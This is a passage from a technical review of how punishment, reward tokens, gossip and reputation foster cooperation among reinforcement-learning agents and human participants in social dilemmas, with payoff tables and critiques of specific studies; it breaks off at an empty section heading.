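An agent that punished another lost 10 points of reward, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher received a refund of 7 points in one version of the experiment and 12 in the other.

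| Act | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Punishing a defector, refund of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, refund of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Even after the refund of 7 points, a punisher here gives up 3 points to take 3 from the target. In experiments with people, a punisher usually gives up only 1 point to take 3.

Punishment can nevertheless make cooperation the better choice within a single round. If defecting saves c = 1, as in the donation game used so far, and the fine is 3, a learner does better to cooperate whenever defecting raises its risk of punishment by more than 33 percentage points. Because the fine arrives in the same round as the act, a learner can connect the two much more easily than it can connect an act with help from a stranger a round later.

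### Why nobody punished at a loss

With the refund of 7, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection. The cause is second-order free riding. Every agent benefits if somebody punishes defectors, but an agent that punishes ends up 3 points worse off than one that leaves it to others.

In this version, punishers had to recover their losses through reputation and partner choice. Punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation twice as much as cooperating did, and an agent with an attractive reputation could expect to play more games because more agents would choose it. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that these two mechanisms are not enough to overcome second-order free riding among learning agents.

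However, the design made it hard for them to succeed. Half of the combinations had no partner choice, so punishers had few ways to benefit from a good reputation. Where agents did choose partners, popularity brought little benefit at first, because extra games against defectors don't bring the benefits of cooperation. Any benefit also came late, since agents chose partners only between episodes. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Dasgupta and Musolesi used, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35% of its value.

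The punishing network also had the credit problem that affected Q-learners under stern judging, because its input left out the agent's own reputation. It could learn about the immediate loss of 3 points but had no direct way to link punishment to a better reputation.

When Dasgupta and Musolesi added reputations to that input, apparently with the larger refund, the populations fell back into defection. The form of the reputations may be part of the reason. They were running totals that never reset, so they could reach many thousands over 20,000 rounds, while a move is 0 or 1. Neural networks often learn poorly from inputs on such different scales. Labeling each agent good or bad would be a better test.

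### Reputation without punishment

Dasgupta and Musolesi also removed both punishment and partner choice. The agents all ended up defecting, even though they could still respond to reputations and to their partner's previous move, and still played ten rounds with the same partner. Dasgupta and Musolesi take this as further evidence that reputation works only in combination with other mechanisms.

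The evidence shows only that reputations without punishment fail to produce cooperation under image scoring. Dasgupta and Musolesi's reputation rule amounts to image scoring when there is no punishment. Q-learners in experiments by Smit and Santos and by Chiva Gil also failed to cooperate under image scoring, but they cooperated under stern judging, which Dasgupta and Musolesi did not test.

### From unjust punishment to cooperation

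With the refund of 12, all six combinations led to cooperation. Populations with direct punishment took the longest.

| Episode | Populations with direct punishment |
|---|---|
| Before 140 | Agents often punish cooperators, and defection is common |
| 140–160 | Punishment of defectors starts to rise |
| About 265 | Agents that punish have learned to target only defectors |
| About 350 | Cooperation rises rapidly |
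| About 475 | Punishment falls to the lowest level of any combination |
| After 750 | Without partner choice, cooperation rises and falls slightly in cycles |

Dasgupta and Musolesi averaged their measurements over 100 episodes, so these timings are approximate. But agents learned whom to punish well before most of them began to cooperate, which fits the idea that just punishment caused the cooperation.

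Exploration probably explains part of the unjust phase. All the networks began by making about 89% of their moves at random, so at least 44% of the early moves in the dilemma were cooperative, and agents punished cooperators and defectors almost equally. An agent that risks the same punishment whether it cooperates or defects has no reason to give up the gains from defecting.

Third-party punishment led to cooperation sooner. Until about episode 210, populations that used only this form had the highest share of punishments that were just. It is not clear why third parties judged better from the start. Their playing networks' extra input, reputations, can't explain the early advantage, because in a separate test of third-party punishment with partner choice, agents without that input cooperated more during the first 750 episodes. The agents with reputations overtook them only later.

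Populations with both forms punished justly within the first 100 episodes and were the fastest to cooperate. Each defector faced two possible fines per round instead of one, which made defection less profitable and gave agents twice as many examples to learn from.

### Why the most cooperative groups earned least

The ranking by cooperation was the reverse of the ranking by earnings.

| Who can punish | Onset of cooperation | Final cooperation | Final group reward |
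|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Latest, about episode 350 | Lowest, about 90% with partner choice | Highest |
| Outsiders | Earlier | Higher | Intermediate |
| Both | Earliest | Highest | Lowest |

The difference lies mainly in unjust punishment. Each time an agent punishes a cooperator, the two lose 13 points between them. That is more than the 8 points two cooperators earn together in a round of the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Populations with direct punishment learned not to punish cooperators, while those with third-party punishment never fully did. Populations with both forms had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake.

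Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that third-party punishers learned too little because cooperation spread so quickly that they saw few defectors. This explanation is incomplete because agents in a cooperative population have plenty of chances to discover that they lose 10 points for punishing a cooperator.

The exploration settings may have contributed. The exploration rate of the punishing network never fell below 0.2, so an agent that preferred not to punish would still have punished at random one time in ten. Two cooperators would then lose an average of 2.6 points per round with one form of punishment and 5.2 points with both. This could explain the low earnings of the combined populations, but not the gap between direct and third-party punishment, because both offer the same number of opportunities to punish. Random punishment at this rate is also hard to reconcile with the finding that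 direct punishers eventually targeted only defectors, unless the published figures leave out random moves.

With direct punishment, about a tenth of the population still defected. Dasgupta and Musolesi say this is because punishment fell after cooperation spread, which reduced the pressure on the remaining defectors. But total punishment falls because there are fewer defectors to punish. Each defector's incentive depends on its own risk of a fine, and other agents still made a profit of 2 points by punishing it.

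Partner choice made less difference than the form of punishment. Agents in every population learned to choose cooperators almost all the time. They did not favour punishers in general, but under direct punishment they came to favour agents that punished justly. Partner choice raised cooperation and smoothed out the late cycles under direct punishment, but slightly slowed the spread of cooperation under third-party punishment.

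Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied which acts counted toward a reputation. For the first 500 episodes, agents cooperated most when reputations recorded only punishment. Cooperation in those populations then fell, and reputations that also recorded moves in the dilemma led to more cooperation. A record of punishment may be more informative while almost everyone defects, and less so once few defectors are left to punish.

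The main patterns found with five agents also held in populations of up to 30. Cooperation emerged at similar rates, and larger populations with third-party punishment cooperated slightly more.

### Is the comparison with reputation fair?

With a refund of 12 points, an agent gains by punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the refund to an internal reward for doing justice, or to a legal system that lets enforcers take an offender's property. But the offender here loses only 3 points, so at least 9 of the 12 must come from outside the group. Someone also has to verify that the target defected.

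The populations that relied on reputation alone got no comparable support. When punishers made no profit, punishment did no better than reputation, and both ended in defection. The experiment therefore shows that subsidized punishment works better than unsubsidized reputation, but not which would work better with the same support. Reputation has also succeeded with support, for example when Anastassacos and colleagues added fixed discriminators.

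An agent loses 10 points when it punishes a defector, and one of the two refunds is also above 10 while the other is below. Punishing therefore brings an immediate net gain with the larger refund and a net loss with the smaller one. Learners that respond only to their immediate payoff would produce the same results as those reported. Testing refunds of 9 or 9.5 would show whether reputation can make up for at least a small loss.

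A designer who can identify defectors could reward cooperators instead of subsidizing punishment. In the donation game with c = 1, a reward of slightly more than 1 point per cooperative act would make cooperation the better choice for everyone. However, these rewards would have to continue indefinitely, so subsidizing punishment has the advantage that the subsidies shrink as defectors disappear.

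Even with the refund, universal defection also leaves agents worse off than mutual cooperation. If everyone in the donation game defected and punished their partner, each agent would gain 2 points from punishing and lose 3 from being punished, for a total of −1 per round. If everyone cooperated and nobody punished, each would gain 4.

The refunds presumably count toward the group's total reward. Without them, each justified punishment would lower that total by 13 points instead of 1. Direct punishment would probably still rank first at the end of training, because these populations punish the least, but it could rank lower earlier in training.

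### Rewarding others with tokens

Agents can also influence one another with rewards. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) presents MATE, a protocol in which agents reward their neighbours with an acknowledgment when things are going well, and the neighbours accept or reject it.

After every step, an agent checks whether its situation has improved. The simpler of two measures compares its latest reward with the average of its past rewards. The other also counts expected future rewards:

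improvement = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

If the result is zero or more, the agent sends each neighbour a token, which the neighbour counts as a reward of fixed size. The neighbour then adds the token to its own latest reward and runs the same check. It returns a reward of the same size if the result is zero or more, and a penalty otherwise.

The donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 shows how this changes the incentives. The table gives an agent's reward when tokens are worth 1 point, both agents' past rewards average 2, and they use the simpler measure.

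| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 0 |

Two cooperators earn 4 points each from the game. This is above their average, so they exchange and accept tokens, which adds 2 points each. A defector that exploits a cooperator earns 5 points and sends a token. The cooperator gets −1 from the game and 1 from the token, which is still below its average of 2, so it returns a penalty that leaves the defector with 4. Cooperating is now better than defecting against a cooperator and no worse against a defector.

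These incentives change as agents get used to cooperating. Past rewards include tokens, so the average soon rises slightly above 4 and cooperators stop thanking each other. A defector would still send a token after earning 5, and its partner would still reject it. Defecting then earns 5 minus the token's value, compared with 4 for cooperating. By this calculation, cooperation is stable only if a token is worth more than the cost of helping, c.

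In three social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, agents using MATE reached and maintained significantly higher levels of cooperation than agents using earlier methods of mutual reward. Several of those methods let agents reward but not penalise one another, which made generous agents easy to exploit. MATE also needs less information, because an agent communicates only with its neighbours and does not need to know their goals or rewards.

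The method avoids second-order free riding partly by assumption. Agents create tokens without giving up any reward, and they send them when the protocol requires it, not when they choose to. The penalty for exploitation works only because the defector thanks its victim. If the defector stayed silent, it would keep all 5 points. Phan and colleagues recognized that agents might break the protocol, and they ran simulations in which some did and in which messages got lost.

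### Learning what a group punishes

Dasgupta and Musolesi defined for their agents which punishments were just. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents instead learned what their group disapproved of by observing whom others punished.

Each agent trained a classifier, a neural network that predicted whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The training data were public, so every agent could learn from every opportunity to punish, including those that nobody took. An agent received a bonus for punishing someone if its classifier predicted that the group would do so, and a penalty twice as large if the classifier predicted that the group would not. Doing nothing brought neither a bonus nor a penalty.

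Vinitsky and colleagues tested these actor-critic agents in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents eat berries of three colours and can replant patches in a different colour. Berries grow faster when more of the patches share their colour, so the group does best to settle on one colour. Half of the agents get double rewards from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples do not grow if the group cleans both kinds equally, so the agents must concentrate on one.

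An agent's colour in these games shows which berry it last planted or which pollution it last cleaned, and eating can turn the agent grey. The colour serves as a simple public reputation because other agents can use it to recognize free riders whose actions they did not see.

Agents punish one another with a short-range beam. A hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second hit on a marked agent removes it from the game for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Agents also have selfish reasons to use the beam, because a frozen rival can't compete for food.

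Agents with the classifier and bonus were better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution than agents without them, and they earned more even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They punished about as often as the other agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game. As in the experiment by Dasgupta and Musolesi, whom agents punished mattered more than how much they punished.

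Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to punish one behaviour slightly more often early in training, the classifiers learn the pattern, the bonus encourages all agents to follow it, and the pattern grows stronger. This helps a group coordinate, but it does not ensure a good outcome, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

The effect also depended on when the classifiers stopped learning. Vinitsky and colleagues normally froze them after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the cleaning game, earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. Free riding declined quickly in the first 100 million steps, so the classifiers may have forgotten how the group used to treat it. Or random hits on cooperators may have trained the classifiers to predict punishment for cooperating.

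Public information also helped. Agents that learned only from punishment they observed themselves earned less than agents that could see all punishment, but more than agents without a classifier. This supports sharing records of punishment as well as records of cooperation.

The bonus solves second-order free riding much as the refund of 12 points does, except that the agent generates it internally. The agents learned whom to punish, but their designers built in the incentive to punish as the group does. These results therefore do not explain why a self-interested learner would help enforce a norm.

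### Gossip and punishment among people

Experiments with people allow a more even comparison, because researchers can give some groups a way to spread reputations and others a way to punish. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) recruited 265 Americans online to play a public goods game in groups of four. In each of four rounds, participants received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each contributed point therefore returned only half a point to the contributor. Participants never played with the same person twice.

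Some participants could gossip by sending free notes about group members to those members' next partners. Others could punish by giving up 1 point to take 3 from a group member. A third set could do both, and a control group could do neither.

| Measure | Without gossip | With gossip | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution per round | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
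| Total earnings | 55.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 55.2 |

The effect of gossip on contributions was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and the overall effect of punishment was not significant (p = 0.23). Contributions tended to be higher with punishment in the last two rounds, so four rounds may have been too few for punishment to take full effect.

The difference in earnings is clearer, but the averages leave out an important detail. Participants would have earned 40 points if nobody had contributed and 80 if everyone had contributed everything. The averages and the reported differences between conditions imply the following earnings for each condition.

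| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Gossip | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Gossip on its own raised earnings by only about 3 points. Similar comparisons in the study have a standard error of about 3, so this gain could easily be due to chance. When participants could also punish, gossip raised earnings by 13 points. The clearest economic benefit of gossip in this experiment was that people punished each other less, which avoided much of the loss in earnings that punishment causes.

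Afterwards, participants played two rounds of a trust game with new partners and could no longer gossip or punish. An investor could send up to 10 points, and the recipient received triple the amount sent and could return some of it. Participants who had been able to gossip earlier sent 7.9 points and returned 40% on average, compared with 6.4 points and 32% for the others. Earlier punishment had no significant effect on either measure. Gossip may thus have a lasting influence, though this was tested for only two rounds immediately after the first game.

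Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the notes not only spread reputations but also contained praise or criticism that showed readers how much they ought to give. The experimenters also had to stand in for participants who failed to log in or dropped out, and they used the same fixed strategy in every condition.

The comparison also favours gossip because gossiping cost nothing and the control group had no reputations. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) criticize this kind of control in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, because it cannot separate the effect of gossip from the effect of having any reputation system. They also point out that earlier experiments focused on gossip meant to help the receiver. In their own study, gossip promoted cooperation only when people gossiped for that reason.

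Punishment can work better in longer games. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) ran a public goods game for 40 rounds. Contributions rose steadily when participants could pay to reduce others' earnings. When they could only send free messages of disapproval, contributions declined after the early rounds and were eventually no higher than in the control group. Such messages are not gossip, because they do not warn a future partner, but the result shows that criticism can lose its effect when it has no consequences.

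Whether punishment raises earnings depends on many other features of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 of them across 360 experimental conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently increased contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The features also interact. For example, how much a longer game improves the effect of punishment depends on whether the players can communicate. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, punishment without gossip reduced earnings by about 23%, which is well within this range but is weak evidence about other games.

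Outside the laboratory, people can choose how to respond to an offender, for example by confronting them or gossiping about them. Molho, Tybur and colleagues collected 1,507 reports of norm violations from 257 people for *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*. Participants were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victims, so people seem to use direct punishment and gossip in different situations.

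## Reputation that changes how agents learn

Reputation can also change how agents learn. In two models from 2026, it determines how much weight an agent gives to its neighbours' payoffs, or how often the agent tries an action at random. In both models, agents are on a square grid and each plays only with its four nearest neighbours.

### Giving weight to the neighbours' payoffs

In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around. At each step, every agent chooses one action, plays it against its four neighbours and receives the average payoff.

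Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. A defector earns 1 + τ against a cooperator, who gets −τ. (The symbol τ, for temptation, replaces the paper's b because b already stands for the benefit of help in this report.) This is a donation game with cost c = τ and benefit b = 1 + τ, so a higher temptation means a lower ratio of benefit to cost.

Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1. It rises by a fixed step when the agent cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects, whoever the neighbours are. This is a form of image scoring, the norm under which Q-learners in earlier experiments failed to cooperate. But these agents do not see reputations. They observe only the number of cooperators among themselves and their neighbours, from 0 to 5. Reputation affects them through the reward:

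reward = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

Here r is the average reputation of the four neighbours. The paper's introduction describes the weight as depending on the agent's own reputation, but the formula and the simulation procedure use the neighbours' average.

Suppose τ = 0.4 and everyone around an agent cooperates. If the agent also cooperates, it and its neighbours each earn 1, so its reward is 1 whatever r is. If it defects, it earns 1.4, while each neighbour earns 1 from three games and −0.4 from the fourth, an average of 0.65.

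| Neighbours' average reputation, r | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 1.325 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.725 |

The agent does better by defecting when its neighbours have a low reputation and by cooperating when they have a high one, although the payoffs of the game are the same in both cases.

In general, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by τ and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + τ)/4. It brings the higher immediate reward if

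r > 4τ/(1 + 5τ)

The next table shows this threshold for four levels of temptation. The last column assumes that established cooperators have a reputation of 1 and established defectors a reputation of 0, so an agent with two cooperating neighbours has r = 0.5.

| Temptation τ | b/c | Reputation r must exceed | Cooperating neighbours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.48 | 2 |
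| 0.42 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.56 | 3 |

### An abrupt switch from cooperation to defection

In the simulations, the learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01. The population could reach full cooperation at every temptation up to 0.42, whichever reputation step Zhao and colleagues used. Above that level, the population switched abruptly from cooperation to full defection, with a narrow range in between where either outcome was possible. At a temptation of τ = 0.47, some runs ended in full defection and others with about 80% cooperation, although they differed only in their random starting conditions and random moves.

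The reward formula helps explain why there are two outcomes. If everyone defects, all reputations fall to 0 and agents care only about their own payoffs, so defecting remains the best choice. If everyone cooperates, all reputations rise to 1 and agents care only about their neighbours' payoffs, so cooperating remains the best choice.

The paper gives no results for the same agents without reputation, but *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline with the same grid, payoffs, observations and learning settings. Without reputation or punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated at τ = 0.1, compared with full cooperation in the reputation model. Reputation therefore seems to account for a little over half of the cooperation at that temptation. The baseline at higher temptations, where the switch occurs, would be more informative.

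Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, also found only modest cooperation without reputation at τ = 0.1. Their agents used the same learning settings but did not count themselves among the cooperators they observed. Cooperation on the grid was highest when each agent had about three neighbours. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only through random moves, and with twelve they kept switching between actions without settling on a stable policy.

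### A fall and a delayed recovery

For roughly the first 10,000 steps, the agents in the reputation model tried both actions widely, and about half of them cooperated. When the temptation to defect was low, cooperation then rose quickly. Near the threshold, cooperation first fell until almost all agents defected, and began to recover only after about 100,000 steps. At still higher temptations, it never recovered.

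The starting reputations probably explain the fall. They are random and average 0.5, so by the formula above, an average agent at the start does better to cooperate if τ is below 1/3 and to defect if it is above. At τ = 0.47, cooperation can therefore survive only where enough cooperators happen to be neighbors.

The recovery can take far longer than 100,000 steps. The published snapshots of a successful run at τ = 0.47 extend to 150 million steps, and cooperating areas were still spreading after 10 million. In an unsuccessful run at the same temptation, cooperators had disappeared by step 100,000. A researcher who stopped the successful run at that point could easily have mistaken it for a failed one.

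Cooperation also falls and then recovers when agents imitate others. In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* (Shigaki, Wang and colleagues, 2013), 10,000 agents on a grid copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. Defectors quickly took over most of the grid, and then the few surviving clusters of cooperators expanded. Shigaki and colleagues call these the enduring and expanding periods, and their snapshots cover both within 100 rounds. An imitator on the edge of a cluster can switch to cooperating as soon as it sees a cooperator earning more, whereas a Q-learner has to learn the value of cooperating from its own rewards.

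### How clusters of cooperators grow

A cooperator surrounded by defectors gets no help. Cooperators in a cluster help one another and have neighbours with good reputations, so the reward formula favours cooperation among them. Whether the cluster spreads depends on the agents at its edge.

At τ = 0.45, agents in the runs that recovered learned on average to cooperate whenever they saw at least two cooperators, counting themselves, and to defect otherwise. A defector just outside the straight edge of a cluster of cooperators has one cooperating neighbour and usually keeps defecting. But if it cooperates at random, the defectors on either side of it along the edge now have two cooperating neighbours and tend to switch. Each switch gives the next defector in the row a second cooperating neighbour, so the row can fill up and form a new edge. Irregular edges grow faster because more of the defectors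 along them already have two cooperating neighbours. Zhao and colleagues compare this process to nucleation, in which small droplets of a liquid form in a gas and grow once they are large enough.

The immediate reward only partly explains the growth. At τ = 0.45, a defector with two established cooperators as neighbours has r = 0.5, and cooperating would lower its immediate reward by about 0.04. Agents still tend to cooperate in this situation, probably because of later rewards. An agent counts itself among the cooperators it observes, so cooperating also moves it into a state with a higher count, which usually has a higher value. The Q-learning rule can credit cooperation with that difference in value, much as it can when agents see their own reputation label.

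Zhao and colleagues also developed equations for how the numbers of cooperating, defecting and mixed pairs of neighbours change. The equations predict an abrupt switch at about τ = 0.45, close to the simulated one. But the equations use only the immediate reward and omit the learning rate and discount factor. They also include a parameter, absent from the simulated agents, for how sensitively agents respond to differences in reward, so the close match may depend partly on the value chosen for it.

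Clusters grow in much the same way without reputation. In the 2024 model, cooperators sometimes punished neighbouring defectors at a loss to themselves. When that loss was 0.4 per defector, penalties of 0.60 to 0.62 left the population defecting, while at penalties of 0.63 to 0.65 cooperation fell and then recovered. Zhao and colleagues found that agents in this model also learned to cooperate once they saw two or more cooperators. The abrupt switch and delayed recovery therefore do not show that reputation works differently from an ordinary incentive.

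### Why slow learning and patience help

With τ = 0.42, cooperation emerged in the reputation model only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. At a high learning rate, one profitable defection can erase most of what an agent has learned about cooperating. Fluctuations can help learners escape mutual defection, but large ones may break up a cluster of cooperators before it can grow.

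A high discount factor (γ) makes a lasting cooperative neighbourhood more valuable to an agent. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total when γ = 0.9 but only 2 when γ = 0.5. Defecting against cooperators earns an extra 0.42 per step, but only while they keep cooperating. An agent with a high discount factor therefore loses more if its defection leads them to stop.

This pattern also appears without reputations. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes it in two Q-learners at τ = 0.2. The players cooperated at a high level when they retained past experience and valued future rewards, and they sustained this cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift.

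Lower learning rates and higher discount factors don't always help, either. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) made each agent's reward a weighted average of its game payoff and its own reputation. The benefit of reputation disappeared when the learning rate was extremely low or the discount factor was very close to 1. They suggest that distant rewards then obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation.

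Another possible reason is that the agents had too little time to learn. When an agent keeps taking the same action in the same state, each update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining error in its estimate, where α is the learning rate. That fraction is 1% when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, but only 0.01% when α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. For such slow learners, the 100,000 steps that Du and colleagues simulated would be enough for only the most frequently updated estimates to settle.

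### Does reputation act as information or as an incentive?

In Zhao and colleagues' model, agents learn from a reward that reputation modifies, as the researchers acknowledge in their theoretical section. This modified reward can make cooperating better than defecting, even though the game's payoffs stay fixed and nobody receives a bonus for having a good reputation. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless argue that reputation promotes cooperation by changing how agents process social information, without directly rewarding cooperation.

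A theorem by Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, offers a formal test. They studied extra rewards that might speed up learning without changing the game's Nash equilibria, the sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An extra reward is guaranteed to leave the equilibria of every game unchanged only if it has this form:

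extra reward = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

The potential can be any fixed number attached to each state. An agent that gains extra reward by moving to a state with a high potential loses it later, so the bonus can guide learning without changing which policy is best in the long run.

The reputation-weighted reward fails this test. Suppose that everyone always cooperates, whatever they observe. In the original game, an agent that switched to defecting would earn 1 + τ at every step instead of 1, so unconditional cooperation is not an equilibrium. With the modified reward, the neighbours' reputations all eventually reach 1, and the agent's reward is then their average payoff. Defecting lowers this reward from 1 to (3 − τ)/4, so the agent loses even if it cares only about the current step, and unconditional cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

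The reward formula also closely resembles one designed as an incentive. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that agree to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. In a two-player game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation becomes the better choice, whatever the partner does, once each player gives away more than a quarter of its reward. In the reputation model, 1 − r corresponds to s. The main differences are that r changes with the neighbours' behaviour and that no agent gives up any of its reward.

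In this model, a neighbour's payoff counts as part of an agent's own goal, and reputation determines how large that part is. The agent credits the payoff to the action it has just taken itself, so it raises its estimate of cooperating if it cooperated while the neighbour profited from defecting. If the agent instead used the payoff as information about what each action earns, it would raise its estimate of defecting.

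Under the definitions above, the model therefore changes the agent's reward but gives it no reputational information. A useful control would fix r at the same value for every agent. If cooperation stayed as high, concern for the neighbours' payoffs would be enough to explain it, but if cooperation fell, it would also matter that reputation directs this concern toward cooperative neighbourhoods.

### Reputation that sets the exploration rate

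Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes the evolution of cooperation*, instead used reputation to determine how often agents act at random. Their grid has 40,000 agents, each of which observes only its own previous action. An agent's exploration rate depends on how its reputation compares with its neighbours':

exploration rate = ε₀^(1 + tanh(η × d))

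Here ε₀ is the baseline rate and d is the agent's reputation minus its neighbours' average, as a share of the full reputation scale. The function tanh keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. The parameter η sets the direction and strength of the effect. The table shows the exploration rates for the baseline of 2% used in most of the simulations.

| Agent's reputation compared with its neighbours' | η = 1 | η = 0 | η = −1 |
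|---|---|---|---|
| Higher by half the scale | 0.3% | 2% | 12.2% |
| Equal | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Lower by half the scale | 12.2% | 2% | 0.3% |

When η is positive, agents with a relatively poor reputation experiment more, which gives them more chances to discover cooperation. Those with a good reputation rarely defect by accident.

Li and colleagues also varied how reputations change. Reputations range from 0 to 100, and cooperation normally adds 1 point while defection subtracts 1. But an agent below 50 gains δ points for cooperating, and an agent at 50 or above loses δ points for defecting. If δ is greater than 1, agents can repair a poor reputation or lose a good one in fewer moves.

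They tested all nine combinations of a negative, zero or positive η with a δ below, equal to or above 1. A positive η and a δ above 1 each increased cooperation, and the two together increased it more. A negative η and a δ below 1 reduced it.

However, agents in these main simulations were also rewarded for their reputations, with a weight θ of 0.6 on reputation and 0.4 on the game payoff. After weighting, reputation could add up to 3.84 points to an agent's reward at each step, and the game could add up to 2.56. Much of the cooperation may therefore come from rewarding agents for their own reputations. Indeed, the differences between exploration rules became smaller as θ increased.

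This reward can also produce a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors, unlike the clusters in the previous model. This happened in simulations with a higher δ of 3 and slightly less temptation, where about 60% of agents cooperated. The extra payoff from defecting grows with the number of cooperating neighbours, but the reputation bonus for cooperating stays the same. Li and colleagues calculate that an agent gets a higher immediate reward by cooperating if none of its neighbours cooperate, and by defecting if any do. At θ = 0.9, cooperating is better in every neighbourhood, and almost all agents cooperated.

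### Separating exploration from reward

Li and colleagues also set θ to 0, which removed reputation's effect on the reward. Agents could not observe reputation either, so it could influence them only through their exploration rates. A positive η still led to more cooperation than a fixed exploration rate, and a negative η led to less. This test isolates an effect of reputation on learning, which the model with neighbours' payoffs does not do.

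In the control, where θ = 0 and the exploration rate is fixed, reputations affect nothing, so δ, which sets how quickly they change, has no effect. If exploration instead depends on reputation while θ stays at 0, a higher δ can increase cooperation only by making exploration rates differ more between cooperators and defectors.

Exploration alone probably has a modest effect. Cooperation was much higher when reputation also counted toward the reward, and with θ = 0.1 most agents still defected. Cooperating is also less risky in this game than in a donation game, because a cooperator that meets a defector earns 0, the same as if it had defected. The same exploration rule might help less in games where cooperating with a defector lowers an agent's payoff.

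Some of the additional cooperation may come from random exploration rather than learning. Half of all random moves are cooperative. With η = 1, a defector whose reputation is lower than its neighbours' by half the scale will cooperate by chance on about 6% of its moves, while a cooperator whose reputation is higher by the same amount will defect by chance on less than 0.2%. This difference raises measured cooperation even if no agent changes its preferred action. Turning off exploration at the end of training and measuring cooperation again would show how much of it the agents had learned.

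## Agents that learn their own rules for judging others

In most of the experiments so far, the designers decided which acts earn a good reputation. Agents that must decide this for themselves face a harder problem, because they get no direct reward for judging well.

Accurate labels mainly benefit the rest of the group, not the agent that assigns them. In a group of 50 discriminators using stern judging, an agent that labels a defector bad gains only if it is the next to meet that defector, a chance of 1 in 49. It can then refuse to help and save the cost c = 1, so the label is worth about 0.02 points to it. Labelling a cooperator bad would be worth just as much, because the agent could then refuse to help the cooperator and keep its own good reputation.

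### What happens when agents choose their own norms

In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, Xu, García and Handfield (2019) let agents choose from 64 combinations of sixteen four-bit norms and four ways of acting on labels. After an encounter, each agent used its own norm to label its partner, and the whole group saw the label. The agents learned socially.

When b was five times c, the smallest groups reached 7% of the cooperation that the best imposed norm produced, and groups of more than 50 reached about 3%. In the long run, strategies that always defect made up over 80% of the population.

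The cause was drift. Discriminators that use stern judging can resist defectors, but an agent that acts like them but judges differently earns practically the same payoff, so its norm can spread by chance. In a group of 50, a newcomer that earns the same as everyone else has a 1 in 50 chance of eventually taking over. Once a poor norm has spread, agents can no longer identify defectors by their labels, so defectors take over. Xu and colleagues compare wrong labels to pollution, which harms everyone and carries no penalty for the polluter.

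They then limited the agents to every possible set of two or three norms. The table shows some of the best sets.

| Norms the agents could choose from | Cooperation, as a share of the best imposed norm |
|---|---|
| Stern judging, simple standing | 85% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, shunning | 46% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, image scoring | 36% |
| Simple standing, shunning | 33% |
| All sixteen | about 3% |

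Stern judging and simple standing differ only in how they judge agents that help a bad partner, so drifting from one to the other does little harm. Adding one more norm to this pair cut cooperation by almost half or more.

These results come from social learning, and the problem could be even worse for self-learning agents. If two ways of judging bring the same reward, a Q-learner's reward estimates for them differ only by chance, so each learner drifts separately. Imitators tend to end up with the same norm. The failure of unaided Q-learners in the decentralised experiment of 2021 fits this explanation.

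### Ratings that change a neighbour's reward

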